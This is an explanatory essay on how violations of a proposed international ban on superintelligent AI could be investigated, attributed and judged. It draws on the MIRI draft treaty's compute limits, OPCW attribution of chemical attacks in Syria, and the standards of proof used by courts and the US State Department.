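# Accusations of cheating under an AI ban: investigation, attribution and false charges

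## What would an accusation under an AI ban involve?

A ban on developing advanced AI would be an international agreement in which states promise not to build AI systems beyond some limit, and not to let anyone on their territory build them. Such proposals usually target artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Members would have good reason to watch one another, and sooner or later one would accuse another of cheating. Arms control has a long record of such accusations. Some proved true, some were honest mistakes, and some served the accuser's purposes whatever the facts were.

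Public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no such ban in force, and governments are still arguing about whether to start negotiations. At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported that the organisers did not aim to adopt a treaty or binding rules there. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September that would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control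 of military SI*. The long-running UN talks in Geneva on "killer robots" concern a separate matter, weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They produced only an agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### The MIRI draft

Detailed drafts of a ban exist, and one includes full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains fifteen articles, with commentary on most of the drafting choices. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Their proposal, the MIRI draft, would halt progress towards artificial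 superintelligence (ASI) until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states would join. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet.

The draft would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove that a half-trained model meets this definition, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft therefore regulates the amount of computation used in training, which inspectors can count, at least in principle. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step on a chip. The draft also limits hardware, measured against Nvidia's H100 chip.

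| Limit | What it applies to | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | The state must report the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibition |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Prohibition |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any linked or co-located set of AI chips | The chips must sit in a declared facility under supervision |

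These limits are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the prohibited level. By 2025 developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. A violation would therefore closely resemble what AI companies did openly before the ban, and many people would know how to do it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

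The hardware limit affects how long a small unsupervised cluster would take to reach the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, would need 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days at the same speed per chip.

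The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was trying to create ASI. An accuser would have to show how large the run was, but not what it was for, which would be nearly impossible to prove. A hospital system that trained a large diagnostic model without permission would therefore be in the same legal position as a secret superintelligence project, even though the draft allows the supervising body to approve medical work above the limit.

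### From charge to consequence

Suppose a treaty with these limits is in force. One member state's satellites spot a warehouse in another. The building has far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs and draws power day and night. A dealer's records suggest that some 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, disappeared on the way to a declared site nearby. The host state's register of chip clusters does not list the warehouse. The accusing state believes somebody inside is training a model using more than 10^24 FLOP.

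At this stage there is only an *allegation*, a claim nobody has investigated yet. This one contains two separate charges, that the host has an undeclared cluster and that someone used it for a prohibited run. The accuser also has to decide how much to reveal. Treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. A government may be willing to publish a satellite photograph but refuse to say how it got the dealer's records.

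The next stage, *fact-finding*, aims to establish whether a prohibited act happened, without saying who did it. If inspectors get in and count 1,000 chips, they have settled the first charge, perhaps in an afternoon. The count does not settle the second charge, because the chips might have been running an existing model for customers, which the draft permits in supervised facilities, or training something below the limit. A 12-day run may well have finished before the inspectors arrive. They would then depend on computer logs and on the trained model itself, which is a file, and whoever ran the job would have had time to delete the logs and take the file away.

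Even if inspectors find convincing logs, someone still has to work out whose training run it was, which is called *attribution*. The building may belong to a property company, the chips to its tenant, and the training code to a customer on another continent. Scher and colleagues mention a company in one country that hires a person in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft bars each state from conducting prohibited training or permitting it on its territory, so the host state is probably in breach whoever started the run. Other governments would still care very much whether the host government ordered the run or failed to notice it. *Misattribution* means blaming the wrong actor or treating an accident as a deliberate act.

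A *finding of non-compliance* is a formal decision by a treaty body that a state has broken its obligations. Technical evidence informs the decision, but governments usually make it, and they also consider their alliances and trade. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree on the finding. The last stage is the *remedy*, which is the other members' response to the breach. It can range from extra monitoring to the surrender of chips, economic sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

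Real disputes do not follow this order. A government may name the culprit on the first day, before anyone has established that there was a violation. An inspectorate may have authority to establish the facts but not to say who was responsible. A state that is frightened enough may go straight from its own suspicion to a remedy. Press reports and diplomats' speeches tend not to distinguish the five steps, so for any accusation it is worth checking which of them somebody has actually completed.

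### Four ways it can turn out

An accusation poses few puzzles if it is true and everyone comes to accept it. Four other outcomes are harder, and the warehouse could lead to any of them.

The charge may be *sincere and wrong*. The chips might turn out to be old graphics cards that a film studio uses for animation, and the dealer's missing shipment a clerical error. This is a false alarm, in which someone reads a signal as a violation when none took place. Conditions under an AI ban would favor false alarms. Scher and colleagues expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same of China. An analyst who starts from that assumption will need only a weak signal to conclude that the other side is cheating.

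The charge may be *fabricated*. The accuser knows that the warehouse is harmless, or does not know or care, and wants sanctions on a rival or a look inside its buildings. A government that believes a rival is cheating may also forge a document to persuade its allies. If the forgery is exposed, it will discredit a charge that could be correct.

The charge may also be *true and denied*, as when the host trained the model, moved it elsewhere, and now says the building had only been rendering cartoons. Finally, there may be *a violation that nobody reports*, because no satellite observed the site, the staff kept quiet, or a friendly government saw something and preferred not to embarrass an ally. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers legal protection and asylum partly because satellites and spies may miss what happens inside places such as military bases.

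The first three are hard for an outsider to tell apart, since each consists of a charge followed by a denial. Innocent and guilty states both deny the charge, so the denial is almost worthless as evidence. Telling the cases apart depends on whether an investigator whom both sides accept can get to the site in time. The unreported violation produces no accusation, so the number of accusations under a treaty is a poor guide to how much cheating goes on.

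### The existing treaties

Scher and colleagues took many of their provisions from older agreements, and nearly all experience with such accusations comes from those agreements.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it and inspects sites that members declare. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

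The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear activities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and it monitors more than 700 declared facilities. It also uses information from member states. Scher and colleagues note that states gave it satellite images and documents about undeclared enrichment in Iran, and that it sought a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence. An accuser's secret information can therefore start an international investigation, which is useful when the information is good.

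Serious cases under all these arrangements tend to end up at the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each can veto any substantive resolution. A permanent member can therefore block action against itself or a state it protects. This is a serious limitation for an AI ban, because the United States and China, whose compliance would matter most, both hold a veto.

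### Use and development

Much of what investigators have learned comes from cases where someone used a weapon or was accused of using one. A chemical attack leaves symptoms that doctors can examine, traces in blood and soil, and fragments of the munition. Investigators can divide a sample among several laboratories and record everyone who handled it (the chain of custody). They may argue for years about who was responsible, but they often have physical evidence that something happened.

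A ban on development applies before anyone has been hurt. The CWC and the BWC cover development as well as finished weapons, and a laboratory that works on a banned agent can look very much like one that works on a vaccine or a pesticide. Nuclear programmes are somewhat easier to detect, because enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton swab. Training an AI model leaves no such residue. It uses electricity, produces heat and a file, and leaves the chips unchanged. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They consider the prospects unclear at 1,000, the size of the invented warehouse, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. But the signs of a data centre, mostly its power draw and physical footprint, show only that somebody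 has the capacity to break the rule, not that anybody has broken it.

Negotiators have sometimes dealt with this by leaving out what they could not check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids states to use or transfer them but does not forbid making them. The MIRI draft cannot do this, since its premise is that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would be a catastrophe. It has to forbid the activity itself before there are any victims to examine, even on clusters so small that its authors doubt anyone could reliably find them.

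## How have international bodies identified who used chemical weapons?

Most of the recent efforts to identify who used chemical weapons concern attacks in Syria's civil war. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks, and President Bashar Assad's government declared chemical weapons at 26 sites, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Sarin and chlorine attacks continued for years, and the government denied responsibility. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish that chemicals had been used, but not who had used them. The UN Security Council then set up a separate body to identify those responsible, but Russia's veto ended it two years later. OPCW members responded by voting to have the OPCW identify them itself.

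### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

The Fact-Finding Mission's mandate did not extend to identifying who had used chemical weapons. It interviewed witnesses, collected samples and stated how likely it was that chemicals had been used. For three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, it judged their use "very likely" in two cases and "more than likely" in the other. The OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019) reports that by June 2019 the mission had found use or likely use in at least 39 incidents since April 2014.

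In 2015 the Security Council, Russia included, voted unanimously to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a body of both the UN and the OPCW, to identify the people, groups or governments that had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks. The Mechanism attributed six of the 39 incidents. Its report of 26 October 2017 made the last two attributions, blaming the Syrian government for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun that April and Islamic State for a sulfur mustard attack at Umm Hawsh in September 2016. The finding against Islamic State, an enemy of Damascus, is weak evidence of impartiality, because nobody on the Security Council was going to defend the group.

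The United States struck Shayrat, a Syrian airbase, on 7 April 2017, three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun and more than six months before the Mechanism reported who was responsible.

### Four failed votes

The Mechanism's mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. On 24 October, the Security Council considered a draft resolution to extend it for a year. The report on Khan Shaykhun was due two days later, and Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, proposed adjourning until 7 November so that members could read it first. The Council rejected his proposal by 8 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions. The extension received 11 votes in favour, but Russia vetoed it, Bolivia also voted against it, and China and Kazakhstan abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

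Nebenzia argued that the Council should receive the report, discuss it, and only then decide on the Mechanism's future. Britain's ambassador replied that linking the mandate to the report was itself politicisation. I think most readers would agree that Britain had the better argument, since an investigator who keeps his job only if a powerful member likes his findings is hardly independent. The timing still looked odd, and Bolivia's ambassador asked why anyone would call a vote knowing it would end in a veto. Supporters of the draft answered that they feared a gap in the mandate. After a late renewal in 2016, the Mechanism had been unable to work for months, and many experienced staff had left.

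Two more votes on year-long extensions failed on 16 November. The next evening, hours before the mandate ran out, Japan proposed extending it by 30 days. Its draft also asked the UN Secretary-General to submit proposals on the Mechanism's structure and methods within 20 days. Twelve members voted in favour, Bolivia and Russia voted against, and China abstained, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) recorded.

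By then Russia had been in possession of the report for three weeks, so its argument about timing no longer applied. It still objected to the Mechanism's methods, chiefly over access to the sites and the custody of samples. Nebenzia told the Council that he could accept an extension only if it corrected "fundamental flaws", and he had proposed his own draft. Some of this criticism had support beyond Assad's allies. Egypt, which voted for the extension on 24 October and again on 17 November, also wanted better methods and visits to sites in Syria. The American representative had said in October that accusations of partiality would prove unfounded if examined closely.

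Japan's draft would have opened a review of the methods within three weeks, and the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, said its text was virtually the same as part of Russia's own proposal. Russia vetoed the draft, which is hard to explain by a wish for better methods.

### Attribution by majority vote

All members of the CWC sit in the Conference of the States Parties, and none has a veto. On 27 June 2018 two-thirds of the Conference voted to have the OPCW's own staff identify perpetrators, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*. The decision (C-SS-4/DEC.3) covered incidents in Syria where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the Mechanism had not issued a report. The new Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work in June 2019, about nineteen months after the Mechanism closed. Chlorine attacks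 on the towns of Saraqib and Douma took place between those dates.

The vote allowed investigators to name culprits despite Russia's veto, but the IIT cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. It is not a court, and it cannot rule that a state has broken the treaty. It reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares files for criminal prosecutors. OPCW members decide whether the state has broken the treaty. They can send grave cases to the Security Council, where Russia can still veto sanctions or the use of force.

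In 2019 the team and its supporting staff came from thirteen countries, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. The team set aside the six incidents that the Mechanism had attributed and ranked the other 33 by severity, by the amount and apparent reliability of the existing evidence, and by the chemical involved. It shortlisted nine and started with three attacks on Ltamenah, which happened close together in time and place.

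### Ltamenah, March 2017

In March 2017 armed groups advanced to within five kilometres of Hama, a city in west-central Syria, close enough to launch rockets at its airbase. One of their supply hubs was Ltamenah, a town about 24 kilometres north-west of the city. The IIT's account (OPCW, 2020) describes three chemical attacks there that month. Soon after sunrise on 24 March, a Syrian Su-22 jet from Shayrat dropped a sarin bomb south of the town, affecting at least 16 people. The next afternoon a military helicopter from Hama dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of Ltamenah's hospital. The gas affected at least 30 people, including a surgeon who died a few hours later. On 30 March another Su-22 dropped a second sarin bomb, which affected at least 60 people.

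The team reached each of these conclusions with "reasonable grounds to believe", the level of certainty that fact-finding commissions commonly use. Over nine months, it conducted 20 interviews in five countries and obtained analyses from six laboratories, according to the OPCW's *IIT Coordinator's Remarks on the First Report* (2020). Syria refused to deal with the team or let it visit the sites. The team drew no inference from the refusal. This was fair, because a government may have reasons other than guilt to keep investigators out.

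The investigators first listed the ways each attack could have happened. Somebody might have dropped the chemicals from the air, launched them from the ground, or brought them to the site and released them. Somebody might also have added chemicals after an ordinary explosion to "stage" an attack and blame the government, as Syrian officials claimed their enemies did. The IIT treated a staged release of real chemicals as a use of chemical weapons, so it could have named the rebels if the evidence had implicated them.

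Much of the evidence was consistent with either a bombing or a hoax. On the mornings of both sarin attacks, the wind was light and a layer of warmer air lay above the cold ground, conditions that favour the use of sarin. The team acknowledged that a hoaxer who knew about weather could have picked the same hour. The craters were too small for a bomb full of explosive and about right for one with a small charge to burst it open, but the team also acknowledged that someone on the ground could have made similar ones with the right amount of explosive.

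Investigators had good evidence that Syrian aircraft were near Ltamenah. Opposition areas relied on networks of spotters who watched airbases, listened to pilots' radio traffic and warned people to take shelter. Their records and other flight data showed an Su-22 leaving Shayrat at 5:36 on 30 March, flying north at about 5:50 and landing again at 6:03. Only the Syrian air force flew that type in the area. But observers counted at least 221 sorties from Shayrat that month, so a Syrian jet near Ltamenah at dawn was not unusual. The flight times show that the air force had the opportunity to carry out the attack, but they do little to rule out a hoax.

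Metal fragments from the sarin attacks are stronger evidence of who was responsible. Specialists matched them to the M4000, a 350-kilogram bomb that, as far as the IIT could establish, only Syria built. A membrane divides the bomb into two compartments, with methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF) in the front and a mixture of isopropanol and hexamine in the rear. Before the bomb is loaded onto the aircraft, a paddle pierces the membrane and stirs the ingredients to make sarin.

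Local people collected the fragments, which reached the OPCW indirectly. Its Fact-Finding Mission received the pieces from the 24 March crater on 19 February 2018, almost eleven months after the attack. For one piece, part of a bomb's nose, the team reconstructed the chain of custody from videos whose location it could verify, OPCW paperwork and interviews with the people involved. It excluded a second piece, a sheet of corroded metal, because it could not fully reconstruct the chain of custody and the metal's origin was uncertain.

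The strongest physical evidence against a hoax came from the 30 March site, where collectors had recovered two filling plugs and part of a mixing paddle. The plugs were intact, and technicians had great trouble opening them. They found chemicals associated with sarin inside the parts, and the paddle contained grease of the kind that would lubricate its axis. Getting sarin inside sealed parts without leaving signs of tampering would be far harder than splashing it on scrap metal.

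The laboratories then compared the sarin with Syria's own materials. Sarin carries traces of the ingredients and the process used to make it, and the OPCW had samples of DF from the Syrian stockpile. Three laboratories analysed five of them. One laboratory made sarin from two of the samples and, for comparison, from DF of its own. The resulting chemicals correlated strongly with those found at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. The IIT knew of no other state or group that had made sarin in this way.

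Assad's government ruled out the possibility that somebody had stolen its sarin or bombs. It insisted that its stockpile had always been under its full control, and that by November 2013 it had destroyed its M4000s or used them as ordinary bombs. The investigators also considered whether rebels might have collected contaminated fragments from an old range where the army had tested sarin weapons up to 2009. Fighters close to Islamic State had got near the range, but the investigators could not confirm that they ever held it.

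The IIT countered the test-range theory by arguing that a hoaxer would have needed to store the fragments for years and release the chemicals just as a Syrian jet passed overhead. The timing argument is rather weak, given how often jets flew over the area. The team's argument from the lack of publicity is stronger. People who had gone to such lengths to frame the government would presumably have publicised the attack, but the attack of 24 March attracted almost no attention, and the Fact-Finding Mission first heard of it while investigating Khan Shaykhun.

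The public cannot check all of this, because the detailed chemical analysis is in a confidential annex and some of the information about Syrian officers and weapons storage came from governments that the team did not identify. But every member of the OPCW can read the annex, including Syria, the accused state, and Russia, its main defender, so both had the material they would need for a technical reply.

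The attribution of the hospital attack rests on weaker evidence. Chlorine has many industrial uses, and the samples did not show conclusively who had supplied it. Soil and mud near the cylinders contained more chloride than samples taken 50 or 150 metres away, which supports a release of chlorine but does not identify who released it. An independent medical expert who examined the records of 33 patients could not conclude with high confidence that chlorine had caused their symptoms. The team did not obtain the cylinder and had to study it in photographs and videos. A forensic institute estimated that the cylinder was about 38 centimetres wide and the hole in the roof about 60 centimetres. Witnesses described a helicopter circling and dropping an object, and spotters had reported two helicopters leaving Hama 15 to 20 minutes earlier. The attribution depends heavily on the helicopter, because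 the armed groups had no access to the airspace.

The IIT named the air force unit that flew the sarin attacks, the 50th Brigade of the 22nd Air Division, but accepted that it could not prove the specific chain of command behind them. It had information that on 21 March senior Republican Guard officers had told former members of Syria's chemical weapons unit to prepare items for the defence of Hama. It also reasoned that attacks of this kind happen only on orders from the top of the armed forces, which is plausible but is an inference from how armies usually work.

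### The later reports

The IIT had published five reports by mid-2026, covering seven attacks. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, by Abdulghany, an advocate for Syrian victims, gives the full tally.

| Report | Attack | Actor blamed | Time from attack to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force | 3 years |
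| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force | 3 years 2 months |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force | 4 years 9 months |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State | 8 years 5 months |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force | 9 years 3 months |

The team found that a Syrian helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on Saraqib. Syria called the charge "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. In April 2021, the same month, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's treaty rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«المنظمة الدولية لحظر الأسلحة الكيماوية» تعيد حقوق التصويت إلى سوريا*. Syria lost its vote, a penalty the organisation had never before imposed on a member. The punishment was modest for a nerve gas attack, but OPCW members could impose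 it without the Security Council.

The Kafr Zeita investigation was the first in which Syria cooperated. The IIT concluded that a helicopter operating under the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit, had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a cave hospital, injuring 35 people the team could name and affecting dozens more. The OPCW had kept the cylinder in its custody since April 2017, so the investigators could measure and test it directly (OPCW, 2026). They examined its corrosion, its paint and the remains of its brass valve, and used a simulation of more than 40,000 trajectories to assess how it had reached the site. They also considered whether someone had moved a cylinder there from an earlier strike.

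Assad fled on 8 December 2024, while this work was under way. The new government promised full access, and in September 2025 its officials gave the team documents about the attack. The team never visited Kafr Zeita, partly because of logistical and security problems and partly because its experts thought a visit would probably add little after so many years and so much damage to the area.

### The dispute over Douma

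The team's finding on Douma, a town near Damascus, has drawn the most serious criticism. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, the team concluded that a Tiger Forces helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom the team could name. Critics point to leaked internal documents about the Fact-Finding Mission's earlier report, which the OPCW published in March 2019.

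TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, a strongly partisan account, makes the case against the OPCW. It describes a trip to Germany in June 2018 during which toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. The Mission's final report left the trip out of its timeline. In an August 2019 email, a participant named Whelan asked two OPCW officials who had also been on the trip to join him in raising concerns about the omission. He wrote that the organisation owed, at the least, a satisfactory explanation.

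The IIT, however, later investigated for two years. It consulted a different toxicologist and judged the victims' symptoms consistent, overall, with chlorine exposure. Critics reply that this toxicologist is anonymous and that the OPCW has not rebutted the first opinion.

If the account of the German meeting is accurate, it is evidence against the claim that chlorine killed these people. It is less directly relevant to whether a helicopter dropped the cylinders, which is the main issue in attribution. Leaving out an unfavourable expert opinion would still be a serious fault. The IIT handled a similar problem better in its Ltamenah report, where it published the medical expert's doubts about the hospital attack, letting readers decide how much they mattered.

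### What inspectors found after Assad

After the change of government, inspectors could enter places that the accused government had hidden and check whether its denials were true, which investigators can seldom do. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that it had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at undeclared sites. Abdulghany puts the number at more than 70 and lists ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine among the finds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August and, in early November, identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Syria says that it has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

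More may turn up. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reported that the OPCW has information about over 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Assad declared, and plans to visit them all. Some are in dangerous areas. In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, citing the country's cooperation.

These discoveries badly weaken the old government's defence that it had given up its chemical arsenal. It had told the OPCW that it converted 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones, which inspectors could never verify. The hidden weapons show that its declaration was false and make the findings on Ltamenah more believable, but they do not prove that a particular pilot dropped sarin there. Abdulghany argues that the types of bomb recovered are compatible with those used in documented attacks, but he concedes that prosecutors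 would still have to show that a given official knew of the stockpile, helped to hide it or ordered its use.

The new government has its own reasons to expose Assad. It came out of the insurgency that his officials accused of staging attacks, and cooperation helps it get sanctions lifted and attract money for reconstruction. But it seems unlikely to have planted the weapons, because the discoveries fit suspicions that inspectors formed while Assad was still in power. OPCW specialists had been finding gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014, and by October 2024, 26 issues were unresolved.

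### Outside Syria

Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons in their war, but the IIT has no authority to say who carried out any such attack because its mandate covers only incidents on Syrian territory. The CWC applies much more widely. Even a riot-control agent counts as a chemical weapon if it is used as a weapon, so firing tear gas into a trench could break the treaty.

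## How strong must the evidence be before a state is found in breach?

The OPCW's investigators blamed the Syrian air force because they had "reasonable grounds to believe" it was responsible. "Reasonable grounds" is among the least demanding *standards of proof*, which are rules on how strong the evidence must be before a body may state a conclusion. Other bodies have applied stricter standards to states, so evidence that is strong enough for one body may be too weak for another. The *burden of proof* determines who has to prove the case. It normally falls on the accuser, but arms control treaties sometimes place much of it on the accused.

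### From reasonable grounds to full proof

The OPCW team requires enough reliable information for an "ordinarily prudent person" to believe that the suspect was involved, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. UN human rights inquiries often use the same "reasonable grounds" standard, as the commission on North Korea did in 2014. The wording follows the statute of the International Criminal Court, whose judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send a suspect to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The OPCW team called its standard consistent with those of criminal prosecutions, but it matches only the standard for starting a prosecution, which is lower than the one for a conviction.

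A single standard also doesn't show how far the evidence exceeds it. The team used the same phrase for the sarin attacks on Ltamenah, where it had parts of the bombs, and for the chlorine attack on the hospital, where it had only photographs and videos of the cylinder.

The earlier Joint Investigative Mechanism had tried to avoid this problem by grading evidence on a three-level scale. According to The Trench, "overwhelming" evidence was highly convincing, "substantial" evidence was very solid, and "sufficient" evidence was credible and reliable enough to support a finding. The Mechanism claimed to have "sufficient credible and reliable evidence" about the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, which is the language of its lowest grade, but it also described itself as "confident" that Syria was responsible. Readers could reasonably disagree about how sure it was. Rough probabilities would have made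 the grades more useful, since few people could tell "very solid" evidence from "highly convincing" evidence.

The *balance of probabilities*, the usual standard in English civil courts, requires that a claim be more likely true than false. Sir Robert Owen, a British judge, used both this standard and the stricter criminal one in his 2016 report on the death of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer poisoned in London with radioactive polonium. Owen wrote that he was "sure" two named Russians had poisoned Litvinenko, which meant that he had applied the criminal standard. He concluded on the balance of probabilities that Russia's security service had probably directed them and that President Putin had "probably approved" the operation. His report explained what each wording meant, so readers could see that he was more certain about who poisoned Litvinenko than about Putin's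 approval.

"Clear and convincing evidence" is stricter. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which judged claims from the two countries' 1998–2000 war, required it because some of the charges were so grave. The commission declined to apply the higher criminal standard because it was not a criminal court.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, requires the strongest evidence for the gravest charges. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified to seeing mines loaded onto Yugoslav ships. The judges held in 1949 that so grave a charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". They still found Albania responsible,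 because nobody could have laid the minefield without its knowledge and it had failed to warn ships.

The ICJ used a similar approach in 2007, when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. It required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had taken place and that Serbia was responsible. The judges accepted that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but did not attribute it to Serbia. For the lesser charge, that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, they required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation", and Serbia lost. In both cases the court found it easier to hold a government responsible for what it had failed to do than for the act itself. Similarly, an accuser under an AI ban might be able to show that a host government ignored an illegal data centre long before it could show that the government had ordered the training.

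### How the United States grades its accusations

Most accusations never reach a court. Governments make them on their own authority, as the United States does in a yearly report to Congress, which the State Department prepares with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence. The April 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (U.S. Department of State, 2025), distinguishes a "violation" from a "compliance concern". A violation is conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a binding treaty. A compliance concern arises when it has reason to suspect a breach but doubts about the facts or the law have kept it from reaching a determination. For promises that are not legally binding, such as a voluntary halt to nuclear testing, the department uses the term "adherence" instead of "compliance".

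| Charge | Wording in the April 2025 report | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, biological weapons | "maintains an offensive biological warfare program and is in violation" | Violation |
| Iran, nuclear inspections | "constitute a violation of its obligation to accept safeguards" | Violation |
| China, research on toxins | "raises concerns regarding its compliance" | Compliance concern |
| China and Russia, halt to nuclear tests | "remains concerned" | Adherence concern |
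| Burma, past nuclear work | "available evidence does not support a conclusion that Burma violated" the treaty | No violation found in 2024, though concern remains |

This vocabulary is helpful because it lets a government express suspicion without claiming proof. It also lets a government draw fine distinctions, as when the State Department held that Iran had broken its duty to accept inspections but assessed that Iran was not manufacturing a nuclear weapon.

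Outsiders cannot tell from the grades how good the evidence is. Some findings appear only in secret annexes, and the department does not say how much doubt lowers a finding from a violation to a concern. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized an earlier edition for offering little evidence for its charges. The United States also judges its own compliance as well as that of the states it accuses, and in the 2025 edition it found itself in compliance with all its obligations.

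Officials can drop the careful wording. In February 2026 Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno announced that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, according to Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). Ten months earlier the department had only been "concerned" about Chinese testing. DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which weakens the seismic waves from an explosion. Robert Floyd, who heads the international body that monitors for nuclear tests, replied that it had detected no event matching a test on that date and that later analysis had not changed this. Either could be right, since a small enough muffled test might escape the sensors. But if an accuser can attribute a missing signal to concealment, the monitors' data cannot clear the accused.

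### Moving the burden to the accused

In its 2025 report, the State Department also faults China over biological weapons that China allegedly made decades ago. The department believes that China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, and expects China to prove that it destroyed or converted the programme as the BWC requires. It says no available information shows that China did so.

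The ICJ has been reluctant to shift the burden of proof to the accused state. In the Corfu Channel case, it recognised that a victim may be unable to collect evidence on another state's territory, and allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But it also held that Albania's control of its own waters did not by itself shift the burden. When Bosnia complained that Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's records, the court did not shift the burden either.

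The IAEA has more freedom. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements, promising to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. If the inspectors cannot verify that a state has diverted none of this material to weapons, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors may report the state to the UN Security Council without having to show that any uranium went into a bomb.

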